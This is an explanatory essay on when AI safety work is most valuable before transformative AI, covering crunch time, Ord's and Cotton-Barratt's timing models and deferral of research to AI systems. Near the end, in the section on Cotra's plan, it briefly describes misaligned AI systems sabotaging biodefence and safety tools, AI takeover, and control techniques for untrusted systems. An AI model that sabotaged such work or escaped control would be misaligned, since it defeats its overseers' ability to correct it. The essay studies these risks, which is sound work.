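# When AI safety work counts most: timing, roles and warnings before transformative AI

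## What is the last phase before transformative AI, and why does timing matter?

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes, whether because the systems pursue goals their makers did not intend or because people use them to do harm. The researchers, officials, funders and AI company staff who work on it have limited working years, money and political goodwill, and they have to decide when to use them. Much of what they fear would come from systems that nobody has built yet. Starting now means guessing what those systems will be like, but people who wait until the systems are nearly here, so that they can guess less, may find they have no time left. The argument over whether time or knowledge of the systems matters more depends on a few terms that authors use in different ways.

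### Transformative AI and the intelligence explosion

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Karnofsky (2016) set out the term in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The definition depends on the AI's effects, not on how it thinks or how many human tasks it can do. The better-known term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) instead usually means AI that can do any mental task a person can.

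People have come to use the term AGI loosely. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours about a New York panel whose moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do. Seven or eight of about ten panellists expected it by 2030. Eight then said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the coming decade. When Cotra pressed some of them, they backed off and said that in a way AGI was already here.

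Defining transformative AI by its consequences has its own problems. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, and thought the mistake understandable. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares several versions of the definition and finds the central phrase, "comparable to the industrial revolution", vague. Even if AI outperformed people in a wide array of jobs, it is far from obvious what would make the resulting change comparable.

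Growth rates give a rough sense of how large the change could be. According to Cotra, the most advanced economies grew by perhaps 0.1% a year in 3000 BC, by well under 1% before the industrial revolution and by about 2% a year since. An economy doubles in about 700 years at 0.1% growth and in about 35 years at 2%. Some people expect AI to add 0.3 percentage points to today's growth, which would be welcome but not transformative. Others expect growth to peak at 1,000% a year or more. Cotra finds that how worried people are about AI closely tracks how much growth they expect, so much of the apparent disagreement about safety comes from disagreement about growth.

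An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI automates AI research and progress becomes much faster as a result. AI systems take over the work of finding better designs and training methods. Each new system is a better researcher than the last, and its owner can run many copies of it, so the next one arrives sooner. This software loop is the first of three described in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI. In the other two, which are slower, AI improves the design of chips and then expands their production. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, notes that in some economic models many years of progress at the current rate fit into months, but nobody has watched the full process happen.

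As of November 2026, AI research is partly automated. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) that METR found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with human researchers still in control.

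The arrival date is when transformative AI comes, or when AI research becomes fully automatic; researchers mostly use the term "timelines". These two events can happen at different times. One company's research could be fully automatic for a year before the outside world saw change on the scale of an industrial revolution. Part of the confusion over the "last phase" comes from people counting back from different events.

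### Where authors draw the limits of crunch time

Authors roughly agree that crunch time is the last phase before transformative AI, when the systems that matter exist or are about to. In *How do we prepare for final crunch time*, Eli Tyre used the term for the last few months to few years. Tyre added "final" to distinguish this from an older usage, in which humanity was already in crunch time and would be for the rest of the century. Readers forgot the "final", and Tyre later regretted the choice of words. Since then, the period the term covers has varied considerably.

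| Version | Begins | Ends | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyre's "final crunch time" | When only the last stretch remains | Transformative AI | A few months to a few years |
| The run-up to a critical deployment | Shortly before developers deploy the models on which the outcome depends | That deployment | Not fixed |
| From training to internal use | A developer has trained the first model that could cause a catastrophe | The developer puts it to work inside the company | As long as the developer holds the model back |
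| Cotra's window, as told to 80,000 Hours | AI has fully or almost fully automated AI research | Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability | Six, twelve or eighteen months |
| The "early period" | Now | A month or two after humanity's capacity for research on AI strategy reaches 100 times today's | Perhaps five years; the range runs from 1.5 to 15 |

The third version is the strictest. Some safety researchers hold that about 90% of the real work will fall in that gap, because until then the system they care about does not exist and every experiment has to use a stand-in. They also expect that keeping a finished model idle could cost a developer something like a billion dollars of revenue a day, with rivals close behind, so nobody can count on the gap being long.

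The strict version of crunch time may not overlap with Cotra's at all. A company cannot automate its research with a model that it has not yet put to work internally, so if the first model able to cause a catastrophe is also the one that automates research, the strict crunch time ends just as Cotra's window opens. Cotra thinks the systems that first automate research may well not be very dangerous themselves, and that the dangerous ones would follow within the window, in which case the two periods would overlap. So "most of the work happens in crunch time" can be true on one definition and false on another, even when people agree on the facts.

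The early period is the time when humans still do nearly all the thinking about strategy, so it is closer to the opposite of a crunch time. People who use the term want to know which decisions cannot wait until AI systems can help with them. The period ends somewhere near the start of Cotra's window, though perhaps well before or after, because AI may become able to improve AI earlier or later than it becomes able to reason about politics.

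Cotra says her window depends on three conditions. There must be a period when AI systems already help greatly with safety research but are not yet beyond control; people must be able to see it coming; and it must last at least six months to a year without a drastic slowdown in AI development. If a system crossed some threshold and became superintelligent within days or weeks, there would be no window. If the systems were instead brilliant at AI research but poor at everything else, everyone would know that time was short, but the new labour would be of little use for, say, biodefence or policy. Her partial answer is that much of safety research resembles ordinary AI research, and that people could direct systems good at improving AI to develop the skills those systems lack.

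All these versions assume that there is one last phase. *What's going on with 'crunch time'?* (2023) starts instead from all the decisions that affect how transformative AI turns out. Some matter more than others, and how easily they can be influenced depends on who is trying, though nobody can influence past decisions. Crunch time is then a dense cluster of important decisions that people can still influence. The cluster might last a day or five years, involve one actor or many thousands, and come at different times for people in government and people in AI companies. There might also be no such cluster if the decisive choices have already been made, if they come in several separate groups, or if human influence gradually fades. A company that keeps adding and swapping parts of a large AI system, without distinct training and release stages, may learn only afterwards when the system as a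 whole became dangerous.

I find no reason in the literature to expect tidiness here, and the concept earns its place mainly as a switch.

The same post describes crunch time as a signal to switch from improving one's position to aiming for direct effects. A reader who replied to Tyre's post had a similar use in mind, for people who have better uses of their time than AI safety now but would make it their main work once crunch time began. This only works if they can tell when it has begun. Someone will act if their estimate of the probability that crunch time has begun jumps from 5% to 65%, but may never act if it stays around 48% for years.

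### What changes near the end

Safety researchers will have stronger tools in the last phase before transformative AI, because the AI systems that create the danger can also run experiments, check the work of other AI systems and find flaws in critical software before attackers do. The problems will also be clearer, since researchers who study deception in AI systems will be able to examine the critical models instead of guessing how they will work. Developers will also be able to make a dangerous model safe through extra training or a slower release, which they can't do before the model exists.

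More people in governments, companies and the general public will be paying attention to AI, so proposals that are ignored now may get a hearing. But more people will also join the field, and an adviser who is one of a handful working on a question today may then be one of thousands. How much a person gains or loses from this probably depends on whether their work needs an audience or is valuable because few others are doing it.

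Time will be short, and some work cannot be sped up. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra says, for example, that stockpiles of vaccines and protective equipment take a long time to build, and that AI systems may be frighteningly capable in biology before they are any good at running factories.

Several of these differences appear only if people realise they are in the last phase. A company with a large enough lead could keep its best systems to itself, and everyone outside would then have less time but none of the added attention. People might learn where they are from two kinds of signal. A fire alarm makes it common knowledge that acting now is reasonable, whether or not it is strong evidence. Everyone knows it, and knows that the others know it. A warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that shows, or that people take to show, that a much worse one is possible.

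### Probability times leverage

Since nobody knows the arrival date, a plan has to be judged across several possible futures at once. The value of an action *a* is

V(a) = Σ P(s) × L(a, s)

where the sum runs over the scenarios *s*, P(s) is the probability of a scenario, and L(a, s) is the action's leverage there: the expected effect of a unit of effort, given that this scenario is the real one. Forethought separates the same two quantities and then studies only the second. A scenario can be an arrival date, or a date together with other facts, such as how fast progress is afterwards. "Spend the money now" and "keep the money for crunch time" count as two different actions, so the question of early or late work becomes a comparison of two sums.

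Suppose, with invented probabilities, that AI research becomes fully automatic in either 2027 (30%) or 2035 (70%). A researcher can choose between two plans. Plan A prepares existing safety techniques for immediate use. It averts 3 units of risk if the date is 2027, but only 0.2 if it is 2035, because better techniques will have replaced the existing ones by then. Plan B trains students, who will avert 1 unit if the date is 2035 but will still be studying in 2027.

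- Plan A: 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 1.04
- Plan B: 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.70

Plan A is the better choice, even though the scenario it is made for is less than half as likely as the other. The researcher should switch to Plan B only if the probability of 2027 falls below about 21%. Planning for the most likely date would have led to the wrong choice. Considering only the higher leverage in 2027 would also be a mistake, because the right plan depends on how likely 2027 is.

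The same reduction in risk may also be worth more in one scenario than in another. To value work that makes AI takeover (AI systems seizing control from humanity) less likely, Forethought multiplies the reduction in risk by the value of the future without a takeover. It roughly estimates that this future is 30 to 50% more valuable if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, mainly because a few people are more likely to end up with extreme power if automation comes very early. At 50%, someone who could cut the risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would have more leverage in the 2027 scenario only if they could cut it by more than 1.5 points there.

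With a premium of 40% on 2035, Plan A comes to about 1.10 and Plan B to 0.98, and the probability at which the researcher should switch rises from 21% to 27%. The better choice stays the same, but by a small margin, and Forethought presents the note as rough work and says it has limited confidence in the methods and conclusions.

Work that aims to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, counts only if humanity avoids AI takeover, so the size of the improvement is multiplied by the probability of avoiding takeover. Forethought thinks this probability is higher when AI arrives later, so later scenarios get more weight for this kind of work than for work against takeover.

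Leverage also changes as people act on it. The figures for Plan A apply to the next unit of effort, and the tenth researcher to polish the same techniques will add less than the first. Once enough researchers have worked on those techniques, the next one does more good by teaching students, even if the probabilities have not changed.

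## Which safety work gains from being done early, and which from waiting?

An hour of teaching and an hour of technical research change in value at different rates as transformative AI approaches. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord tried to work out which kinds of effort should come first. The essay covers all existential risks, meaning those that threaten humanity's survival or its long-term prospects, with AI as the main example. Ord found one broad reason to leave work until later and four reasons to start early.

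### One reason to wait and four to start

The reason to wait is nearsightedness, meaning that people see less clearly how likely a distant problem is, what form it will take and what would help. Ord imagines a researcher who spends ten years on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She might then find that AI was not the largest risk, that she had picked a minor part of it, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that regulation mattered more than technical work. She couldn't be blamed for not knowing, but starting so early made her results depend on luck. Later researchers will also have better tools, which matters even more if AI systems end up doing most of the research.

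The first reason to start early is course setting, which means changing the direction of a whole effort. If a movement is training specialists in one risk when it needs generalists, every year it waits to change course adds people with the wrong skills.

Self-improvement covers anything that lastingly raises what a person or organisation can do and takes little to maintain, such as a degree, political influence or a lower risk that the organisation collapses. Its benefit depends on how many years remain to use it. Someone with 25 working years left who spends two of them on training has 23 left to use it, so the training makes up for the lost time if it raises yearly output by about 9%. With three years left, the same training leaves one year of work, so yearly output would have to triple.

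Growth is labour that produces more labour. Money invested in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. A movement can grow faster through recruitment, at double-digit percentages a year, until it has reached most of the people inclined to join. Ord thought an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of labour later. He also warned that a movement that grows too fast may change its values or fall apart.

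Serial depth is the need to do some steps in order. Builders can't start the tenth storey before the ninth is standing, however many of them there are. If avoiding a risk takes several rounds of research, each depending on the last, the first has to start early enough for all of them to be finished before the risk arrives. Ord was less certain of this effect than of the other four, because the business examples he knew suggested lead times of a couple of years at most.

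In 2014 he concluded from these effects that course setting, self-improvement and growth should come first, along with gathering general-purpose resources such as money and influence, which people can later direct to whatever turns out to matter. He thought most direct research on specific risks should come later. He expected the best career advice to shift over the following decades from movement building to gathering flexible resources and then to specialist technical work.

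Ord thought it "quite plausible" that specific research done at the time was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that labour spent on growth or better direction could produce ten times as much value. Both figures are his judgements, neither measured nor derived from data, and he asked for quantitative work on the question.

### Compounding over 25 years and over three

One unit of effort takes about 24 years to grow tenfold at 10% a year, and just over ten years at 25%. Ord expected enough time for either, since he concluded that most of the risk lay 25 to 35 years away. He relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading researchers in the group.

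The expected dates are now much nearer. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord gives 2038 as his median for transformative AI, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He reports that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord's date is close to the one in the old survey, so less time remains mostly because twelve years have passed.

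| Years until the arrival date | One unit of effort at 10% growth a year | One unit of effort at 25% growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 4 (Kokotajlo's median) | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 12 (Ord's median) | 3.1 | 15 |
| 25 (the near end of the 2014 range) | 11 | 265 |
| 35 (the far end) | 28 | about 2,500 |

The largest numbers are upper limits, since few movements could grow by 25% a year for decades without running out of likely recruits. Such rates are realistic over shorter periods. By a rough count, the full-time staff of technical AI safety organisations grew by about 21% a year between 2010 and 2025, to around 600 people. If earlier workers had caused all the growth, a unit of effort from 2014 would have become about eight by 2025 at that rate. The real multiple is probably lower, because some of the newcomers would have arrived anyway as AI became more impressive. Funding in effective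 altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, grew faster for a while, at roughly 37% a year from 2015 to 2021, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*.

No entry in the table is below one, so on those figures alone recruiting would always look better than direct research. But the table doesn't account for wasted effort. If half the recruiting effort is wasted because people leave or never find a useful role, one unit of recruiting yields between 5 and 132 units of later work over 25 years. On Ord's estimate, one unit of direct research keeps less than a tenth of its value over the same period, so recruiting is still more than fifty times as valuable.

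Over three years, the recruiter's yield falls to between 0.67 and 0.98 units. Direct research also loses far less of its value to nearsightedness over such a short period. If it keeps 80% of its value, it is worth more than recruiting at the slower growth rate and slightly less at the faster one. If recruits also need two years of training before the compounding starts, direct research is worth more at both rates.

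So Ord's advice reverses if transformative AI is close enough, but 2038 is too far away for that. Over twelve years, recruiting still yields between 1.6 and 7.3 units after the same overhead, while direct research yields at most one. Recruiting passes one unit after about three years at 25% growth and about seven at 10%. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2029 should therefore plan differently from someone who expects it in 2038, even if they agree about everything else in the essay. Neither has to reject Ord's schedule, since it always put specialist work last.

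With less time left, serial depth becomes a more important reason to start early and growth a less important one. Serial depth was the weakest reason in 2014, but it is now among the strongest for anyone who expects transformative AI soon. Suppose a project needs five research steps in sequence, each taking six months that extra staff can't shorten. With 25 years left, a team could wait more than 22 years before starting. With three years left, it could wait only six months.

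Ord still defends slow projects. In an interview that Wiblin (2026) summarises in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he says that the risk of being overtaken by AI might cut the expected value of a five-year project by 20% or even 50%, but that this hardly matters if the project would otherwise achieve 10 or 100 times as much. The arithmetic is correct, but a tenfold gain requires an unusual opportunity, because ordinary growth is too slow. Compounding at 10 to 25% a year for five years multiplies value by 1.6 to 3, which makes up for a 20% loss at either rate but for a 50% loss only at the higher one.

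Such openings exist. In 2009 Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members donate part of their income. It has more than 10,000 members, according to Forethought. Ten years ago, when Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, the phrase was unfamiliar. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. However, Ord chose examples that worked. They show that very large multiples sometimes happen, but not how often, which someone starting a five-year project needs to know.

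### Cotton-Barratt's model of an uncertain date

All these calculations assume the date is known. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied to Ord by dropping that assumption. It argues that uncertainty about the date is a reason to do more direct work early than Ord's picture suggests.

The model starts from diminishing returns, which Cotton-Barratt had derived in an earlier essay from ignorance about how hard a problem is. Suppose that solving it could take anything from 100 to 100,000 researcher-years, and nobody knows even the order of magnitude. That range contains about ten doublings, and with no reason to favour any of them, each adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success. The doubling from 100 to 200 costs 100 researcher-years. The doubling from 50,000 to 100,000 costs 50,000 and buys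 the same 10 points. In general, if the plausible difficulty runs from *x* to *y* and the field will spend *z* in total, one more unit raises the chance of success by

1 / (z × ln(y/x))

An extra researcher-year is therefore worth a tenth as much in a field where people will do ten times as much work. The rule fails if a problem includes a large block of routine work that must be finished before anything can succeed, or if a slow method requiring a known amount of effort would solve the problem anyway.

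If AI comes soon, there will have been less time for others to work on safety, so the total will be small and each extra unit will count for more. People alive later can still prepare for a late arrival, but only those working now can prepare for an early one. Cotton-Barratt split the future into AI *soon* (S), within 20 years of 2015, and AI *later* (L), 20 to 70 years away. The value *v* of a little extra work aimed at each then compares as

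v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here *p* is the probability of the scenario, *n* is how relevant today's work will be in that scenario, discounted for nearsightedness, and *r* is the total work the problem will receive before the deadline. Researchers at the institute supplied estimates.

| Ratio | Range of estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
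| Relevance of today's work, soon to later | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work the problem will receive, later to soon | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
| Work already done by 2015, later to soon | 1 to 10 | 3 |

The first three medians multiply to about 3.3, which makes work aimed at AI coming soon about three times as valuable as work aimed at AI coming later, although the researchers thought the early date much less likely.

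This first model assumes that work today has no effect on how much others do. A second model assumes the opposite, that all work on a problem leads others to do more, so a field that is 1% larger now stays 1% larger until the deadline. The comparison then depends only on the probabilities and on the work already done. Work aimed at the earlier date is worth 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, times as much as work aimed at the later date, which makes the later work about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie between the two models.

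The second model's diminishing returns cancel out the growth in the table. At 25% a year, one unit becomes 265 over 25 years, but the rest of the field also grows 265-fold, and each unit then achieves 1/265 as much. Recruiting that makes the field 1% larger is therefore worth about the same whether AI arrives in 3 years or in 25. Direct research that attracts nobody to the field is worth more if AI arrives sooner, because it makes up a larger share of all the work done by then.

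The numbers are too uncertain to rely on heavily. The first model gives 0.12 with the lowest estimate in every row and 153 with the highest. Cotton-Barratt says that using a different researcher's estimates might reverse the conclusion, and that a different rate of diminishing returns could also change it substantially. A firmer finding is that neither kind of work beats the other by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good opportunity of one kind will often beat a typical opportunity of the other.

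The probabilities have changed since then. A median ratio of 0.22 means roughly an 18% chance that AI would come in the first 20 years, by 2035, given that it came within 70. If that chance had been 50% and the other medians had stayed the same, the first model would have given 15 and the second 3. The second model favours preparing for early dates once their chance passes 25%. With the odds that many forecasters give now, both models would have favoured preparing for an early arrival in 2015.

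Cotton-Barratt suspected that people would avoid such work because they hate to look silly. Someone who spends 20 years preparing for an event with a 1% chance will almost certainly seem afterwards to have wasted the time. In *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*, the post that announced the report, he listed studying the designs most likely to lead to advanced AI, developing ways to contain it, and collecting good data on human values as candidates. He thought all of them might prove useless and still be worth trying.

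Ord treats nearsightedness as a reason to put off work on a distant problem, while Cotton-Barratt treats it as a reason to work on the near version of the problem, whose shape people can see. EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation* uses it as Cotton-Barratt does and recommends a mixture of work aimed at different dates. The two uses are compatible, but only Ord's supports waiting.

### Do early workers only take the easy problems?

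A commenter on Ord's essay on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, gave another argument for starting early. If safety research is expanding, someone who works sooner does a larger share of the total. A second commenter replied that this is no advantage, because early workers take the easiest problems and leave harder ones for later workers, who therefore achieve less, and the two effects should cancel.

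The reply is right if everyone knows when AI will arrive. Suppose it will arrive in exactly 50 years and the field will have put in 1,000 researcher-years by then. One more researcher-year makes the total 1,001, whether it comes now or in year 40. If an early researcher solves an easy problem, somebody else would have solved it anyway. Her extra year lets the field get to a harder problem that it would otherwise not have reached.

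In the first reader's example, however, AI arrives in either 10 or 50 years, and most of the research happens after year 20. If AI arrives in year 10, the later workers come too late to contribute, so nobody else works on the easy problems and no cancellation occurs.

Suppose, for illustration, that the field completes 100 researcher-years of work if AI comes in 10 years and 1,000 if it comes in 50. With Cotton-Barratt's diminishing returns, an extra researcher-year is then worth 10 points in the first case and 1 in the second. If the early date has a 10% chance, the expected value of a researcher-year spent now is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 points. Waiting until year 20 lowers that to 0.9, because the work contributes nothing if AI comes early.

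Nearsightedness reduces the advantage of starting now. If work done now keeps only a tenth of its value in the 50-year case, its total drops to 1.09, still slightly better than waiting. If it also keeps only half its value in the 10-year case, the total is 0.59 and waiting is better. The early date would then need a chance of at least about 15% to justify starting now. So the dispute depends on whether an early arrival is likely enough, and neglected enough, to outweigh the work that people will waste by guessing wrong.

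The second commenter made an exception for fields where the amount of new research depends on how much people have already done, because solving an easy problem early then brings forward everything that follows. They doubted that AI safety worked this way and suggested cultured meat as a likelier case. Nobody has cleanly separated the two causes of growth in AI safety, which are earlier research attracting more research and AI itself causing alarm. Ord's own exceptions, though, assume that earlier research has some effect.

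### When early research pays in other ways

Ord still wanted some people to do research in 2014, because he thought early research could help with course setting, self-improvement or growth. Some specialist work has to come early because nobody can set a course without knowing whether a risk is credible and which parts of it matter. Other early research can make a subject respectable enough for mainstream academics to take up, and they may then do far more work on it than the pioneers did. A movement also needs something concrete to show its donors and recruits, and it would struggle to survive for decades if it could offer only abstractions.

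A commenter under Ord's essay gave further reasons to start research early. Interesting research is better than talk about research at attracting people who want to do the work rather than discuss it. Trying to solve a concrete problem also teaches things that planning does not, just as software developers learn from an early version of a program. And a movement that waits for a supposedly better time may disband or lose its members' interest before then. The commenter added that somebody eventually has to do the work, and that early exploration is not wasted if researchers publish it and do not stay too long on one narrow question.

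Direct research is hard to separate from growing the field, because the same project can solve a problem and train the people who will solve the next one. Forethought argues that research aimed at an early arrival of AI also builds a community that could turn to other problems if AI takes longer. Training people for later work seems less likely to help if AI arrives early, since a student still in training by then will have contributed little.

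In January 2026 Toby Tremlett brought *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* back to the Forum's attention and asked whether the past decade should have gone more to community growth and less to research. One reader thought so, arguing that the biggest problems still needed more talented and powerful people than the movement had, and that other projects had repeatedly drawn resources away from its best sources of growth. The handful of replies is weak evidence, and the decade's work is hard to divide into research and growth because research itself brought in recruits.

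These indirect returns also take time. If a paper persuades a university department to hire in AI safety, the new staff and their students may need five years to produce much. If transformative AI is three years away, most of that benefit comes too late, and the paper's value is mainly what its research achieves directly.

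## If AI systems will do most of the research later, is research now worth doing?

The calculations so far are for human researchers, whose numbers might grow by 25% a year at best. A company can make as many copies of an AI researcher as its computers can run, so the amount of safety research could grow a hundredfold within months. That is a strong reason for deferral, which means leaving a question to later workers, human or AI, who will be better placed to answer it. But AI systems might not work on the deferred questions, and people might not be able to tell whether their answers are right. These doubts matter less when the later researchers are human.

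### The case for deferral

*Which questions can't we punt?* (some authors call deferral "punting") applies the idea to AI strategy, the study of how the transition to advanced AI might go and what people should do about it. The argument has four steps:

1. Strategy researchers have more open questions than they have the people or the time to answer.
2. At some point AI, together with wider human attention, will greatly increase the capacity to answer them.
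3. An extra piece of research done today could then be worth orders of magnitude less than it seems, unless it helps before that point or makes the AI help come sooner or work better.
4. Researchers should therefore give priority to the decisions that people will face before the help arrives, even if other questions matter more in the end.

The third step follows from the diminishing returns in Cotton-Barratt's model, where an extra researcher-year is worth a hundredth as much when the total amount of work is 100 times as large. The argument also assumes, as Cotra's window does, that AI improves fairly continuously, so that small transformations come before large ones.

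For areas that mostly concern the later stages, the essay recommends assuming that a question can wait unless there is a specific reason to study it now. Most areas contain questions of both kinds.

| Area | Leave for later | Take up now |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legal systems for living alongside superintelligent agents | Rules for weaker AI systems that could lead on to later ones |
| AI safety | Plans that drop superintelligence into a world otherwise like today's | Risks from systems short of superintelligence |
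| Coups | Defences against coups that only very strong AI makes possible | Nearer-term concentration of power, and coalitions against later coups |
| Space | How to divide up galaxies and enforce the division | Rough scoping of what might happen, and when |
| Deals with AI systems | Exactly which goals would lead a misaligned system to accept a deal | Whether systems able to make deals will exist when people want to make them |
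| AI welfare | How companies should respond to different kinds of self-report | Which early decisions about AI welfare will be hard to reverse |

The essay gives higher priority to general questions about the next few years, such as which human institutions will still matter, which checks on power will stop working once AI does much of society's work, and what people should automate first. It also favours work on basic concepts, because AI may learn to do strategy research within an existing set of concepts well before it can invent better ones. Even a deferred question should get a brief first look, in case AI help never comes.

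A question that could be left to later AI systems should not always be left to them. *What would adults in the room know about AI risk* separates the questions that AI systems can answer safely and well from those that people ought to answer themselves. For example, an AI system might predict the effects of a constitution better than any lawyer, but people might still want to choose the constitution.

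### When AI help is uncertain

A commenter on the essay accepted the argument for cases where the later work is certain to happen, but doubted that many cases are like that. There might be a 50% chance that AI will do more than 100 times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, and a 50% chance that it will add almost nothing. It might add almost nothing because the intelligence explosion happens inside one company that ignores the question, because answering the question requires skills that AI acquires late, or because people need the answer sooner than expected.

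If AI does exactly 100 times as much work as people have done, a unit of human work keeps 1/101 of its value. Compared with a world where no AI help is coming, its expected value is then

- with a 50% chance of being overtaken: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/101 ≈ 0.50
- with a 90% chance of being overtaken: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/101 ≈ 0.11

So a 50% chance of being overtaken halves the value of working now, and a 90% chance cuts it roughly tenfold. The commenter concluded that a question's timing should be one factor in choosing what to work on, but should not rule any topic out. The value of one person's work varies widely between topics. It isn't rare for someone's best project on a late question to be worth more than twice their best project on an early one, which would offset a 50% chance of being overtaken. The roughly tenfold advantage needed to offset a 90% chance is much rarer.

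The same assumptions show how a whole field should divide its effort. With logarithmic returns, each doubling of the work on a question adds the same value. The next unit is then worth *w/x*, where *w* is the importance of the question and *x* is the work done on it so far. If AI will overtake that work with probability *q*, the next unit is worth about

(1 − q) × w / x

because it counts for almost nothing if AI overtakes it. A field has divided its effort well when nobody could do more good by moving a unit of work to another question. That requires this expression to have the same value, λ, for every question, so

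x = (1 − q) × w / λ

Effort should therefore be proportional to a question's importance multiplied by the chance that AI will not overtake the work. If AI has a 50% chance of overtaking the work on a question, that question should get half as much effort as an equally important one with no such chance. If the chance is 90%, it should get a tenth as much, which is still far more than a quick first look.

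These shares depend on returns being logarithmic. If the value of the next unit of work were inversely proportional to the square of the work already done, the question with a 90% chance of being overtaken should get about 32% as much work as the safe one. If it were inversely proportional to the square root, the share would be about 1%.

One co-author agreed with the mathematics but thought a simple discount was the wrong way to use it. Work on a deferrable question matters mainly in worlds where AI help doesn't arrive, so researchers should assume they are in such a world and ask what would be useful there. Those worlds probably go worse on average, but people might have either more or less leverage in them. Extra work is worth less than the formula implies if the help is missing because events have moved too fast for anyone to use careful research, and more if decision-makers have only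 a few human advisers to rely on.

People may also be able to make timely AI help more likely, and on the commenter's assumptions that could be very valuable. Increasing the work on a question to about 100 times today's amount takes between six and seven doublings. Raising the chance of such an increase from 50% to 51% is worth as much as increasing all the human work on the question by 10%, and raising it from 90% to 91% is worth as much as increasing that work by about 50%. Nobody knows how hard it would be to gain a percentage point, but these figures show why the argument for deferral doesn't apply to work that brings the help forward.

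The two also disagreed about how certain anyone can be that the help will come. The author thought the chance could easily exceed 90% for some questions. For instance, people before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that humanity would have far more capacity to think about space strategy by the time anyone went to the Moon. The commenter thought few questions would pass 90%, since outsiders might have no access to the best tools, AI might master engineering long before philosophy, and new ideas need time to win acceptance. The difference matters because a question with a 90% chance of being overtaken by AI should get a tenth of the effort given to an equally important one that AI will not overtake, while a question with a 99% chance should get only a hundredth.

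### Cotra's plan to redirect AI labour

AI systems will answer the deferred questions only if somebody assigns them to that work. Once AI has automated AI research, companies will by default use nearly all of the AI labour to build still better AI. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra proposes moving as much of that labour as possible to protective work. AI systems would look for ways to keep the next generation from doing harm (control) and to make it pursue the goals people intend (alignment). That generation would then do the same for the one after it. Other systems would find and repair flaws in power grids and weapons systems before attackers found them, develop defences against new diseases, and help people negotiate and make better collective decisions.

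Cotra admits that it can sound crazy to expect the source of a problem to solve it, but points out that this has often happened with general-purpose technologies. Both criminals and police use cars and computers, for example. But societies had decades to adapt to cars, and may have about a year to adapt to AI that can do its own research.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that misaligned systems, whose goals conflict with those of their makers, would be a greater problem for alignment research than for other protective work. Cotra disagreed, arguing that a system that wanted to be able to threaten people with a biological weapon would have a reason to do poor work on biodefence. It would also have a reason to sabotage tools that help people think clearly, which might help them notice that it was misaligned. She therefore treats misalignment as a serious obstacle to the whole plan.

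Cotra's answer is to make the systems useful without first having to trust them. Researchers would combine alignment training with interpretability (examining a model's internal workings) and control techniques (limiting the harm a system can do even if it is trying to cause harm). She is fairly optimistic that this would get useful work out of early systems that are not yet vastly smarter than people. It is hard to decide how much to check, because checking everything slows the research down and checking too little may give the systems a chance to take over. If control fails and the systems help with AI development but refuse to help with safety, she hopes that people would find out and slow AI down. People would then have to do the protective work themselves.

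If the plan fails, Cotra thinks the most likely reason is that companies under competitive pressure will not redirect enough labour, despite what their published safety plans suggest. She imagines a company whose AI labour equals that of 100,000 very capable people and that assigns 100 of them to safety. That is only a sixth of the roughly 600 people now working in technical AI safety. To give the field 100 times its present labour, the company would have to assign about 60,000. Researchers who defer a question because they expect AI labour to be plentiful are therefore also assuming that companies will assign enough of it to safety.

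The argument for deferring research also depends on the kind of work. AI systems learn fastest where success is quick to recognise, as when code runs or fails. It may take a year to find out whether a plan was any good. Cotra's friends in technical safety research get far more help from AI than she does with grant decisions. Strategy research looks more like her work, so the argument for deferral may be weaker for strategy than for technical work, which the essay mostly leaves aside. Cotra suggests that people specialise now in whatever will be hardest for AI, including work with long lead times.

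### Does AI labour add to human work or multiply it?

The commenter's arithmetic treats human and AI research as interchangeable, which *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* calls the additive model. In that model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, and it doesn't matter how much of it is done by people and how much by AI systems. In the multiplicative model, people increasingly act as supervisors, and progress depends on how well they can direct AI research and judge the results, so better human understanding makes every hour of AI labour more productive.

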